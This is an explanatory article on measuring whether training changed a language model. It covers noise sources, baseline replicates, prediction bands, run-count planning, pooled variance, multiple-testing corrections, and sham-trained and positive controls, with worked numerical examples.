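# Noise bands and positive controls in testing whether training changed a language model

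## Noise, baselines and controls: the background

Suppose a language model scores 62 out of 100 on a test, and after its developers train it further on new data, it scores 65. The new data may have helped, but the gain could also be due to chance. If the test has 100 questions, a model that samples its answers at random can get three more right on a second attempt with no training in between. The model may also have improved for a reason unrelated to the content of the new data. For instance, almost any further training on questions and answers might make a model put its final answer where the grading software looks for it. In that case, training on cookery questions would have raised the score by the same three points.

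Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations from the two scores alone, so they use repeated runs and controls, which are extra models put through the same procedure with one thing left out or added. A score that stays at 62 needs the same checks, because the training may have done nothing or the test may be unable to detect its effect.

### Interventions and scores

A training intervention is a deliberate change to a model's training whose effect somebody wants to measure, such as different data, a different recipe or an extra stage. It can come at any point in training, which developers usually divide into four stages.

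- Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text.
- Midtraining continues the same exercise for a shorter time on a selected mix of text, often heavy in mathematics or code.
- Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate a much smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with good answers.
- In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

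The baseline is the model or training run without the intervention. An arm is one condition in an experiment, so the comparison of 62 with 65 has two arms. A replicate is a repeat of one arm that differs only by chance.

A score comes from test items, the model's answers to them, and a grader. For example, *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) puts 120 professional questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files to commercial chatbots. The reference answers break down into 5,414 separate claims. Three language models act as graders and vote on whether the chatbot's answer states a given claim, and the majority decides. The score is the share of claims that pass.

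A model's answers are normally random draws. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero (greedy decoding), it always picks the most likely one.

### Where the variation comes from

Sampling of answers is the easiest source of noise to see. *LongR* (2026), a paper on a training method of the same name for reasoning over long documents, reports three tests of one finished eight-billion-parameter model on the benchmark LongBench v2. Only the random seed for sampling changed between tests, and the scores were 36.23, 37.77 and 35.79, a spread of about two points.

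The choice of test questions adds variation that re-running the test does not reveal. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a model that always gets the same 50 of 100 questions right. If the test's makers had drawn a different 100 questions from the same pool, the model would typically have gotten about five more or five fewer right. In practice, this source of variation can be much larger than the others. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, broke down the variance in scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, and traced 72% of it to differences between questions within a subject.

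Item choice matters only if the claim extends beyond the questions on the test, as it nearly always does. NIST, the US standards institute, noted in a February 2026 report that evaluators may not make clear which kind of accuracy they mean. ExecutiveGov's summary of the report defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance across the wider population of similar questions. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) reports three greedy runs of one vision-language model, with a standard deviation of no more than half a point on each of the five tasks measured. The paper still warns against using that figure to judge whether two models differ, because every run used the same items. Giving both arms of a comparison the same questions cancels part of the noise from item choice, since a hard question is hard for both.

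An automated grader can change its verdict when it grades the same answer again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that language models' verdicts flip on repetition 13.6% of the time on average, at temperature 1. On a long test, most of those flips cancel out. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), up to one verdict in six flipped between identical grading runs, yet repetition explained almost none of the variation in scores. When Shaik and colleagues graded the same answers three times, the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of one run from the average) was 0.15 to 0.18 points. It was 0.25 to 0.45 points when they collected new answers from the chatbots.

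Scores can vary between gradings even when the grader is not a language model. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores AI agents on how much faster they can make a program run, using software that rebuilds the program, checks its output and times it. Regrading the same submissions changed an agent's score by about 1.5 points, while running the same two agents again changed their scores by 2.5 and 4.4 points.

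Swapping the grader changes scores much more than re-running the same one. In *Benchmark Factory*, a grader from a different model family ranked the AI agents in the same order but scored them about 11.5 points higher. Messing found that on a safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and repeated calls for less than 0.5%. The grader can also change without the evaluator intending it, because a provider may upgrade a hosted model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that a version upgrade within one model family shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. If such an upgrade happens between measuring the scores of 62 and 65, it may account for the three-point difference.

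The computing resources available during a test can also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes runs of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six different resource allowances. The model scored 6 points higher with the most generous allowance than with the strictest. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mainly prevented crashes, and scores stayed within noise. Beyond that, the model could install larger software packages and run heavier test programs, and its success rate rose by almost 4 points more. That last gain is hard to call noise, since the extra resources had made the test easier. On SWE-bench, whose coding tasks need less memory, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

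Hardware can change scores on plain question-and-answer tests too. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which accuracy on AIME'24, a set of competition maths problems, varied by up to 9% across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Batch size is the number of requests a server handles together, and changing it can alter the rounding in the server's arithmetic. The study used greedy decoding (temperature zero) throughout, so setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee a repeatable score.

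The remaining source of noise is the training seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), three runs of the final stage of one training recipe, all from the same starting point, produced models that scored 69.2%, 67.7% and 67.2% on the trivia test TriviaQA. The runs repeated only the final stage, so these differences exclude any variation from earlier stages.

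### Evaluation noise on small tests

Evaluation noise is the variation in score when the same finished model is tested repeatedly. It is largest on small tests, where each question counts for more of the score. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine reasoning models 20 times each on three mathematics tests, changing only the evaluation seed. Two of the tests, AIME'24 and AMC'23, have only 30 and 40 problems, so one more right answer adds 3.3 or 2.5 points respectively, and a rise from 62 to 65 would amount to about one problem.

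The paper's text gives a standard deviation across seeds of 5 to 15 points, but its main results table, which uses ten seeds and settings tuned for each model, shows 3.2 to 7.7 points for the same nine models on AIME'24. The lower figures are safer to quote, and they still exceed many of the gains that papers report. For instance, the Open-RS developers applied reinforcement learning to a small DeepSeek model and reported gains of 10 to 15% on several mathematics tests. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged over ten seeds on AIME'24, the DeepSeek baseline scored 28.7 and the three Open-RS models scored 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7, with no statistically significant improvement. DeepScaleR, which was trained from the same baseline, scored 37.0, and its gains held up across the other tests.

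Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, found a much smaller spread on the same 30 problems. They tested fixed models under three evaluation seeds and got standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points. Their models are different, but most of the reduction probably comes from the procedure. They sample 32 answers to every problem and average the results. Averaging 32 independent answers should shrink the spread five- to sixfold, which is about the ratio between the two sets of figures.

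Sampling more answers per problem does not make a set of 30 problems more representative, though. One of the models that Gkountouras and colleagues trained on other problems gained 9.2 points on AIME 2024. When they resampled the test's 30 problems to see how much the gain depended on which ones were included, the 95% interval ran from 2.8 to 16.7 points.

### Training noise

Training noise is the variation in score between models trained by the same recipe with different seeds. Re-testing one finished model, however often, cannot measure it, so researchers have to repeat the training with other seeds.

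*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports both re-testing and retraining variation for one system, a vision-language model adapted by training a short prompt on a few examples. Re-testing a finished version under three seeds moved its object-detection score by at most 0.51 points on any dataset. Retraining from three seeds produced standard deviations of 12 to 43% of the average score. Re-testing alone would have made the system look very stable.

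Training noise is probably near its highest when there are few training examples, and it depends heavily on the training method. In *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026), three seeds of a method that trains an input image ranged from 68.4% to 83.2% on one test, while two methods that train small add-on sets of weights stayed within 1.6 points. Gkountouras and colleagues measured training-seed standard deviations of only 0.3 points on an 83-problem test and 1.7 on AIME 2024. Such figures include some evaluation noise, because each retrained model still has to be tested. Since the range is so wide, researchers can't safely reuse a training-noise figure from someone else's training recipe.

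*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes how training only once per setting nearly produced a false finding. The team had trained a model once on each of four amounts of data, and its error appeared to fall steadily from 0.049 to 0.035 as the data grew. One of the steps passed the usual significance check, which tests whether the change could be due to the particular test items. The team then retrained at all four sizes with three new seeds. The average errors were 0.0397, 0.0403, 0.0407 and 0.0407, so the trend had disappeared. The significance check had correctly accounted for variation between test items, but it did not measure variation between seeds.

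### Frozen, sham-trained and positive controls

A frozen control is an untrained copy of the model that goes through the whole evaluation as if it had been trained. It measures how far the score moves without training. When Gkountouras and colleagues re-tested their untrained base model on AIME 2024, it scored 32.5, 33.5 and 34.0, so a trained model's score of 34 would not have been evidence that training had any effect. Liu and colleagues ran a similar check on their grader by submitting all 32 programs unmodified. The speed-ups should all have been exactly 1, but they ranged from 0.923 to 1.017. Because the scoring rule rewards speed-ups and ignores slow-downs, the unmodified programs scored 0.4% instead of zero.

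A frozen control has no training noise, so it cannot rule out the explanation with the cookery questions. Ruling that out requires a sham-trained control, which is a model trained for the same length on neutral data. It has training noise and any general effect of further training, but not the intervention, so it can be used to test whether any training would have produced the same change. If sham-trained models also average 65, the test shows no effect of the new data. If they average 63, one of the three points comes from training in general and two are left to explain. The score from a single sham run is also subject to training noise, so this control needs several seeds as well.

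Neutral sham data is hard to choose. If the intervention data consists of questions with answers and the sham data is ordinary prose, the sham-trained model never practises the answer format. A gain that comes purely from format will then look like an effect of the content.

Repeated runs of the baseline give the noise band, the range of scores or score differences to expect when nothing has changed. A gain of three points counts as an effect only if it falls outside that band. A band built only from retests of a frozen model will be too narrow for comparing two training runs.

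A positive control is an arm that receives a treatment already known to produce the effect, which shows whether the evaluation could have detected it. Gkountouras and colleagues applied the same idea when they searched for test problems among their training problems. The search found no overlap, but a broken search would also have found none. So they also ran it on 83 problems they knew were in the training set, and it found all 83.

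If a trained model still scores 62, the measured difference is a null result, meaning it can't be distinguished from no effect. The score may have had no headroom because it was already at its ceiling or floor. Or the true effect may be smaller than the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest effect the design would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. A positive control that clearly moves the score shows that the evaluation can detect an effect of about that size, but it could still miss a much weaker one.

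## How to compute a noise band from repeated baseline runs

Comparisons between single runs let through a fair number of useless changes. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026), a paper on paying contributors to open research challenges, cites an estimate, based on 693 runs of unchanged training code, that a one-seed check would credit about one useless change in seven, even with a minimum gain required.

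The spread across several baseline runs gives an estimate of how much an unchanged run is likely to differ from the others.

1. Decide what each replicate has to repeat.
2. Train and test n baseline replicates.
3. Calculate their mean and their standard deviation, s.
4. Turn s into a band, before looking at the intervention's score.
5. Train and test the intervention in the same way, and see whether its score falls outside the band.

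### What a replicate has to repeat

The repeated baseline runs must vary in every way that the intervention run could differ from them by chance, including the training seed if the intervention involves training. If the intervention changes a training recipe, the team reruns the old recipe with new seeds. If it adds a stage to a finished model, the team needs several sham-trained models.

*Projected Distillation* (2026), a paper on teaching models to solve hard problems, shows that re-testing one model can greatly understate the variation between training runs. Three models trained by the same recipe with different seeds scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on the mathematics test MATH-500. Re-testing a single finished model gave a spread about fifty times smaller. A noise band built from those re-tests would have made the second model's low score look like the result of something other than the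 seed.

The gap between training noise and evaluation noise can be smaller. Gkountouras and colleagues found that the two were about the same size, but they had to retrain to find that out. For this reason, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning in Greek, treats seed repeats as the experiment's control condition.

Changing "the seed" can mean different things. In *Who Moved the Frontier?*, it changed the starting weights but not the order of the training data. A band from such runs suits an intervention that keeps the same data order, but it may be too narrow for one that replaces some of the data, because that changes the order too. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measures data-order noise separately, along with the variation between successive checkpoints of one run.

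Other conditions should stay fixed. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) reports that moving the same weights to a different type of graphics processor shifted the score by up to 0.0045 bits per byte, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. When two models are evaluated in the same session, their scores shift together, and the paper compares their difference with the variation between training seeds. When they are evaluated in separate sessions, it compares the difference with 0.0045 instead. In both cases, it highlights only differences of more than twice the figure used for comparison.

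### The band for one new run

Suppose a team trains its baseline from five seeds and gets scores of 61.0, 63.5, 62.0, 60.5 and 63.0. The mean is 62.0. The squared distances from the mean add up to 6.5. Dividing by n − 1, which is 4, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of s = 1.27.

The 95% prediction band for one new run of the same kind is:

mean ± t(n−1) × s × √(1 + 1/n)

The 1 under the square root accounts for random variation in the new run, and the 1/n accounts for error in the baseline mean. The factor t(n−1) comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. It exceeds the usual 1.96 because s is an estimate of the true standard deviation, and it grows quickly as n shrinks. Lecture notes from the University of Maryland, *The prediction interval formulas for the next observation from a normal distribution* (2005), derive the formula for normally distributed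 scores.

For five runs, t(4) is 2.776 and √(1 + 1/5) is 1.095, so the band extends 3.04s on either side of the mean. This gives 62.0 ± 3.9, or 58.1 to 65.9. An intervention score of 65.0 lies inside the band. A sixth baseline run would land at least three points from the mean about one time in ten.

With five baselines, the common shortcut of calling anything beyond two standard deviations an effect flags 14% of unchanged runs, not the 5% people usually have in mind, because it treats both s and the mean as exact. Here the shortcut gives a band of 62.0 ± 2.5, which puts 65.0 outside.

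The highest and lowest baselines make an even worse threshold. A score of 65.0 beats all five baselines, but an unchanged sixth run would have a one-in-six chance of doing the same, because each of the six runs is equally likely to be the highest. It would also have a one-in-six chance of being the lowest. In general, an unchanged run falls outside the range of n baselines with probability 2/(n + 1), so reducing that probability to 5% takes 39 baselines.

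| Baseline runs | Half-width of 95% band, in multiples of s | Unchanged runs beyond mean ± 2s | Unchanged runs beyond highest or lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.97 | 23% | 50% |
| 5 | 3.04 | 14% | 33% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9% | 18% |
| 20 | 2.14 | 7% | 10% |

Going from three baselines to five removes more than a third of the width, while going from ten to twenty removes about a tenth.

The band above splits its 5% false-alarm rate between unusually high and unusually low scores. A team that cares only about gains can put the whole 5% at the top, which lowers the multiplier for five runs to 2.34 and the upper limit to just under 65.0. The example score would then be just above the limit. This choice is legitimate if the team makes it before seeing the result, but making it afterwards doubles the rate of false alarms.

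The formula also depends more heavily than most statistics on the data following a bell curve. Course notes from Worcester Polytechnic Institute warn that a large sample does not correct for skewed data in a prediction interval, as it often does for an average, because a single future observation still comes from the same skewed distribution. The assumption can be reasonable for repeated runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times in each of 12 set-ups on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. A standard test found no significant departure from a bell curve in 11 of the 12, although with only ten runs such a test has little power to detect one.

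When a training recipe is so unstable that some runs collapse, three runs are too few to tell whether a fourth differs. The three MATH-500 scores of 74.9, 31.1 and 68.8 have a standard deviation of about 24 points. Multiplying that by 4.97 gives a band wider than the whole scale from 0 to 100, so no single new run could fall outside it.

### How loosely a few runs fix s

A standard deviation estimated from a few runs is imprecise. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation σ runs from s × √((n−1)/χ²(high)) to s × √((n−1)/χ²(low)), where χ²(high) and χ²(low) cut off the top and bottom 2.5% of the chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For five runs, the interval is 0.60 to 2.87 times s. The team in the example has s = 1.27, so its interval is about 0.8 to 3.7 points. With three runs, the interval is 0.52 to 6.28 times s, and even with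 twenty it is 0.76 to 1.46 times s.

The t multiplier already accounts for the error in estimating s from a few runs. If many teams built bands this way, 95% of unchanged runs would fall inside them. But any one team's band may still be far too narrow because its few baselines happened to land close together, so a suspiciously small s from three runs is a reason to run more baselines.

### How many runs each arm needs

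Extra baselines help only up to a point. Even with endless baselines, the single intervention run would keep its own luck, and the band in the example could not shrink below about ±2.5 points if σ is 1.27. Repeating the intervention helps more. For the average of m new runs, NIST's *Prediction Limits*, a page of statistical software documentation, gives:

mean ± t(n−1) × s × √(1/n + 1/m)

If the team trained the intervention from five seeds as well, the band would narrow from ±3.9 to ±2.2 points. An average of 65.0 would then count as an effect.

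To plan the number of runs in advance, the team needs a guess at σ and the smallest effect δ that it wants to catch. For a two-sided 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detection, the usual approximation is:

runs per arm ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

In the formula, 1.96 sets the threshold, 0.84 gives an 80% chance of clearing it, and the factor of 2 accounts for noise in both arms. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many runs. Solving the formula for the effect size gives the minimum detectable effect for a fixed budget, which is roughly 4σ/√n with n runs in each arm.

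Bjarnason and colleagues calculated these numbers for SWE-bench Verified. Standard deviations across their 12 set-ups ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At the median, detecting a two-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. In the least noisy set-up, 8 runs would be enough to detect a one-point improvement. These figures are for repeated tests of finished models. A comparison of training recipes also includes training noise, so it will usually need more runs, and each run requires training a model as well as testing it.

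For large effects, the formula can give only one or two runs per arm, which is too few because it treats σ as known, and one run per arm provides no estimate of σ. In the example, where σ = 1.27 and the effect is three points, the formula gives three runs per arm. Four or five would be safer if the team has to estimate σ from the same runs.

Establishing a difference smaller than the noise takes many runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of coding agent and model 52 times each on a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. A typical pairing's standard deviation between runs was 0.0107 on the scoring scale, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst averages. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28 to 44% of the time. Separating the agents reliably would have taken roughly 39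 to 113 runs per arm.

Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) use a simpler rule in *SERA*, a paper on training coding agents cheaply. They divide the difference between two methods by the typical standard deviation between runs. They treat ratios below 1 as noise, 1 to 2 as borderline, and above 2 as a likely effect. Their typical standard deviation, 1.2 points, is the median over 78 conditions with three seeds each. In one of their experiments, a setting looked best on two seeds but scored 2.2 points below another setting on the third.

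The meaning of a fixed ratio depends on the number of runs. Two single runs of the same recipe will differ by at least two standard deviations about 16% of the time. For averages of three runs each, this falls to about 1.4%, provided that the standard deviation is well established. Shen and colleagues mostly had three runs and based their 1.2 points on a large amount of data, so the rule was more reliable for them than it would be for a team with two arms and one seed.

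The paper's advice on how many seeds to run is less reliable. Its formula, (2 × standard deviation/effect)², gives about 6 seeds for a one-point effect, but the accompanying table lists about 15. The formula also omits the noise in the second arm and gives only a 50% chance of detecting the effect. The approximation above gives 23 seeds per arm. It is also doubtful that the 1.2-point standard deviation includes training noise, because the paper reports three-seed standard deviations for other developers' finished models too. This suggests the seeds controlled testing in at least some cases.

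### Pooling s across arms

A team that can't afford ten baselines may still have two or three runs of each of several recipes. If the recipes are about equally noisy, their variances can share the work:

pooled s² = Σ (nᵢ − 1)sᵢ² / Σ (nᵢ − 1)

The pooled estimate weights each arm by its degrees of freedom, and the t factor uses the total degrees of freedom. The arms can have different means, because each sᵢ measures spread only around its own arm's mean.

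*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) pools the variance between repeated runs of small language models trained with 16 combinations of ingredients. One combination had five runs, which gave four degrees of freedom, and the other 15 had two runs each, which gave one degree of freedom per pair. The variance of a pair is half the squared difference between its two losses. Pooling all 19 degrees of freedom gave a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats, the unit of the training loss. This estimate is more stable than one from any single combination. The paper warns that the runs shared streams of data, so their errors may be correlated, and that two seeds per combination can't establish that all 16 were equally noisy.

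Before it had repeated runs, the same study estimated its noise from the measured effects, assuming that most ingredients do nothing. This gave an error of 0.0102 nats for an effect, several times the error estimated from the repeated runs. If the study had kept the first estimate, it would have dismissed real effects as noise.

A pooled s can also be used to compare two arms with one run each. The threshold is then t × s × √2, because both runs vary by chance. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a threshold of this kind for tests of sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into separate features. Five repeats of one test gave a standard deviation of 0.002, and the threshold for a difference between two single scores is 0.008, about four times as large.

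Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, use pooling in a much larger comparison. They trained 1.27-billion-parameter models with 54 different tokenizers, the components that cut text into tokens. Repeating all of them would have been very expensive, so they trained extra seeds for only five. They used only repeats from the same period, so that the repeats differed only because of the seed, which changes only the starting weights. The pool has seven degrees of freedom, and the pooled standard deviation for the average over 31 languages is 0.0012 bits per byte.

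Meister and colleagues require a difference in that average to reach about twice the standard deviation of a difference between two runs, or roughly 0.0034. With only seven degrees of freedom, the t factor is 2.36 instead of 2, which would raise the threshold to 0.0040. For single languages they use a much looser threshold, calling a difference "larger than seed variation" once it exceeds one pooled standard deviation. Two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than that almost half the time. Some differences in the study are far too large for the choice of threshold to matter. For Chinese, the standard deviation across the 54 tokenizers was 0.062, while the pooled standard deviation across seeds for a single language was 0.0023.

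### Whether the intervention changes the noise

Every formula so far uses the variation between baseline runs to estimate the noise in the intervention runs. If the intervention makes training less stable, the band will be too narrow, and a lucky or unlucky run will look like an effect.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, tested the assumption that a modified agent's results vary between runs as much as its baseline's. They gave coding agents new search tools and written guidance, without training any model, and measured the effect on success rates and cost. Running every set-up three times would have cost about $7,500, so they ran each of eight baselines three times, ran most of the modified agents once, and used the baseline's noise estimate for those. They then ran nine of the modified set-ups three times to see whether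 the noise had changed.

The noise in the modified agents' success rates was 0.17 to 1.33 times that of their baselines. The noise in their cost was 0.28 to 1.38 times that of their baselines in eight of the nine set-ups, and 2.39 times in the ninth, which combined a code-search tool with one of the cheaper models. When Hu and colleagues judged that set-up by its own noise, its increase in cost still counted as an effect.

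The check is worth copying, but it can detect only large changes. As the paper notes, a standard deviation from three runs has a relative error of about 52%. If two arms are equally noisy and each has three runs, the ratio of their standard deviations will be 2.39 or more about 15% of the time. The one exception may therefore be due to chance, and a set-up whose noise had doubled could easily have passed the check. The nine results together are better evidence, since most of the ratios are below 1.

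The bar that Hu and colleagues set for a single run is more open to criticism. They require a change of at least 1.90 times s, which is √(1 + 1/3) multiplied by 1.645, the normal-curve value for a one-sided 5% test. But when s comes from only three baselines, a run with no real change would move that far in either direction about 24% of the time. The correct multiplier for a two-sided 5% test is 4.97, which would raise the bar for the cost of Claude Code on one benchmark from 16% to 41%.

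If all eight baselines have the same relative noise in cost, we can pool them to estimate it. The pooled standard deviation is about 4.8% with 16 degrees of freedom, which makes the threshold for a single run about 12%. The paper's largest savings, of up to 42%, would be well above that threshold.

A training intervention is more likely than a new tool to change the spread of results, because it alters the process that generates the noise. A higher learning rate or a smaller dataset could easily make results vary more between runs. It is safest to repeat the training run with the intervention several times and use Welch's t-test, which estimates a separate standard deviation for each arm.

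### When a convenient estimate misleads

Teams often have leftover data that look like replicates. *SPRING-5* (Huang, 2026) shows how such data can make noise seem absent. The study tests methods that rewrite tool documentation, the text that an AI agent reads before it calls a piece of software. It trains no model and scores each method by how many calls the agent then needs. The benchmark covers 20 groups of tasks, one for each tool. A method wins on a tool if it brings the number of calls below 90% of the baseline's.

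To find out how often chance alone produces a win, Huang compared evaluations that used byte-identical documentation. He first used results from methods that had finished without editing a tool's documentation, since these were in effect repeats of the baseline. For the stronger of the two models tested, none of these comparisons crossed the win line. He then measured the noise directly by pooling all the baseline runs for all 20 tools and comparing separate batches of them. This time 9.2% of the comparisons crossed the line.

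The unedited cases came from an unrepresentative set of tools. A method edits a tool's documentation in response to signals such as errors or retries, and erratic tools produce more of these. Only 11 of the 20 tools ever went unedited, so the convenient estimate measured noise only in those 11. Their standard deviation between runs averaged 0.026, against 0.134 for the other nine. With the weaker model, all 20 tools went unedited at some point, and the two noise estimates agreed closely, at 11.7% and 11.9%.

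Huang made this mistake in the first analysis, concluding that the stronger model was much less noisy than the weaker one, but the direct measurements overlap across most of their range. A team doing training research could make the same mistake by estimating noise only from runs that nobody had stopped, restarted or discarded. Planned replicates avoid the problem because the team chooses them before it knows the results.

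### Using the same questions in both arms

Pairing can reduce noise without any extra training. If both models answer the same questions, the researcher can take the difference on each question and calculate the standard error of the average difference. Suppose that on 1,000 questions the baseline gets 620 right and the trained model 650. Treated as two separate samples, the three-point gain has a standard error of about 2.2 points and could easily be chance. But if the models disagree on only 90 questions, with the trained model right on 60 and the baseline right on 30, the paired standard error is about 0.9 points, less than a third of the gain. Wang reports that pairing can allow researchers to detect differences several times smaller.

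Pairing by question doesn't reduce training noise, so the paired error can't replace the band from retrained baselines. To claim that its method works on other questions and from other seeds, a team has to account for both sources of noise.

For paired data, the planning formula loses its factor of 2 because there is only one set of differences, so the required number of pairs is about 7.8 × (standard deviation of the differences/δ)². Huang's simulations for SPRING-5 give similar results. With a standard deviation of 0.45 across tools, detecting a difference of 0.20 in the cost ratio requires about 39 tools, and detecting a difference of 0.10 requires 162. With its 20 tools, the benchmark has a 54% chance of detecting the larger difference and a 19% chance of detecting the smaller.

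### Testing many metrics at once

Developers usually check several metrics. If a team checks ten unrelated metrics, each against its own 95% band, there is a 40% chance that at least one falls outside its band even when training has changed nothing.

Each metric needs its own band because noise varies so much between metrics. In the sparse autoencoder study, repeats of one test varied by 0.2% of the average score, while some versions of another varied by 16 to 39%. Meister and colleagues found that seed noise was about six times as large when they included 183 languages that were mostly absent from the training data.

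The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This widens the band sharply when there are few baselines. For ten metrics, the multiplier of s rises from 3.04 to 6.13 with five baselines, but only from 2.14 to 3.25 with twenty. R Documentation's *predIntNorm*, which describes a statistical software function, covers the related case of a single band that must contain several future observations at once.

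Meister and colleagues use a less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which allows some false findings but limits their expected share among the findings reported. The researcher first computes a p-value for each metric, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing has changed. The researcher then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with a threshold of 0.5%, the second with 1%, the third with 1.5% and so on, up to 5% for the tenth. The researcher accepts every result up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. If the two smallest p-values are 0.4% and 0.8% and the rest are all above 5%, the researcher accepts both results, whereas the Bonferroni correction would allow only the first.

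## Positive controls and what a null result can support

A score inside the noise band may mean that the training had no effect, or that the evaluation can't detect the effect it had. Extra baseline runs can't distinguish between these explanations, because they measure only the noise.

### Assay sensitivity

Drug trials have the same problem. If patients on a new antidepressant improve no more than patients on a placebo, the drug may be useless, or the placebo patients may have recovered so well that no drug could have beaten the placebo in that trial. ICH's *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), usually known as E10, is a guideline on such questions shared by regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States. The text published by the FDA, the US drug regulator, defines a trial's assay sensitivity as its "ability to distinguish an effective treatment from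 a less effective or ineffective treatment".

Researchers can check for assay sensitivity by adding a third group of patients, who take a drug already known to work. If the established drug beats the placebo and the new drug doesn't, researchers call the trial negative, and it counts against the new drug. If the established drug doesn't beat the placebo either, they call the trial failed, and it supports no conclusion about the new drug. Failed trials are fairly common. The FDA text lists depression, anxiety, dementia, angina and seasonal allergies among the conditions in which effective drugs do not regularly beat a placebo, even in well-controlled trials.

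In a training experiment, the sham-trained model corresponds to the placebo group, and the positive control corresponds to the group given the established drug. Under E10, a study meant to show that a drug does not cause a particular side effect should ordinarily include another drug that does. Similarly, a developer who reports that fine-tuning left a model's safety intact needs to run the same tests on a model given training known to damage safety.

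### Responsiveness and precision

A null result is informative only if the evaluation is both responsive and precise, two properties that people often conflate as "sensitivity". An evaluation is responsive if its score moves when the effect is present, which a positive control can show. It is precise if its noise band is narrow enough to exclude effects that would matter, which the minimum detectable effect measures. A jammed bathroom scale has no noise because it gives the same reading every time, but it doesn't respond to weight. A scale whose readings vary by five kilos responds to weight, but it can't show whether somebody has lost one kilo.

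Zhang and Yao (2026), in *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back*, describe a null result from a test that was responsive but not precise. Their study is about sound and emotion, not language model training. In one part, they looked for a link between each listener's ratings of musical excerpts and their brain activity. As a positive control, they checked whether the brain recordings could predict how far into the session each excerpt came, which should always be possible because electrodes and alertness drift over time. The control passed for 29 of the 31 listeners. They then tested for the link 248 times and found 9 significant results, where chance alone would produce about 12.

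Although the control worked, Zhang and Yao drew no conclusion from the null result about links of a plausible size, because their analysis would probably have missed them. They checked this by building links of known strength into simulated data and running the same analysis on it. With about 30 rated excerpts per listener, the analysis found a correlation of 0.40 only 10 to 13% of the time and a correlation of 0.20 about 5% of the time, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. An 80% chance of finding the 0.40 correlation would have required 314 excerpts per listener.

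The same paper contains a null result that has both properties. When listeners had a task to do, simple tones produced measurable changes in their brain activity, heart rate and pupils. When they heard the same tones passively, the brain response was just as strong, but the heart and pupil responses were undetectable. The instruments could register those responses, since they had done so during the task. Zhang and Yao also calculated that responses of the same size would almost certainly have been detected in the passive condition. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that the responses were weaker or absent.

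Low precision is also the main limitation of *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026), which studies warnings for AI agents whose software tools return plausible but wrong results. The warnings appear while the agent works, and no model is trained. Across four models, the warnings raised the task completion rate from 10.9% to 28.1%. Panthi and Abdelfattah varied one part of the warning at a time to find out which part helped. Restoring the list of alternative tools added 11.4 points. Neither adding details of the error nor changing when the warning appeared made a detectable difference.

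The minimum detectable effect for those two nulls was about 18 points, so the experiment would probably have missed an effect as large as the tool list's. The error details could therefore matter as much as the list does. Panthi and Abdelfattah say that these nulls do not establish equivalence, but readers could easily conclude from their summary that the details don't matter.

In another of their comparisons, agents completed 35 of 50 tasks with the warnings and 35 without them. The minimum detectable effect was about 23 points, but that figure describes the design's sensitivity before anyone saw the data. The result supports a somewhat tighter limit. Nine tasks succeeded only with the warning and nine only without it, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±17 points around zero. Of 114 pairs of runs where the tools worked properly, five succeeded only with the warnings and five only without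 them. The interval there was only ±5.3 points, because there were more pairs and a much smaller share of them had differing outcomes.

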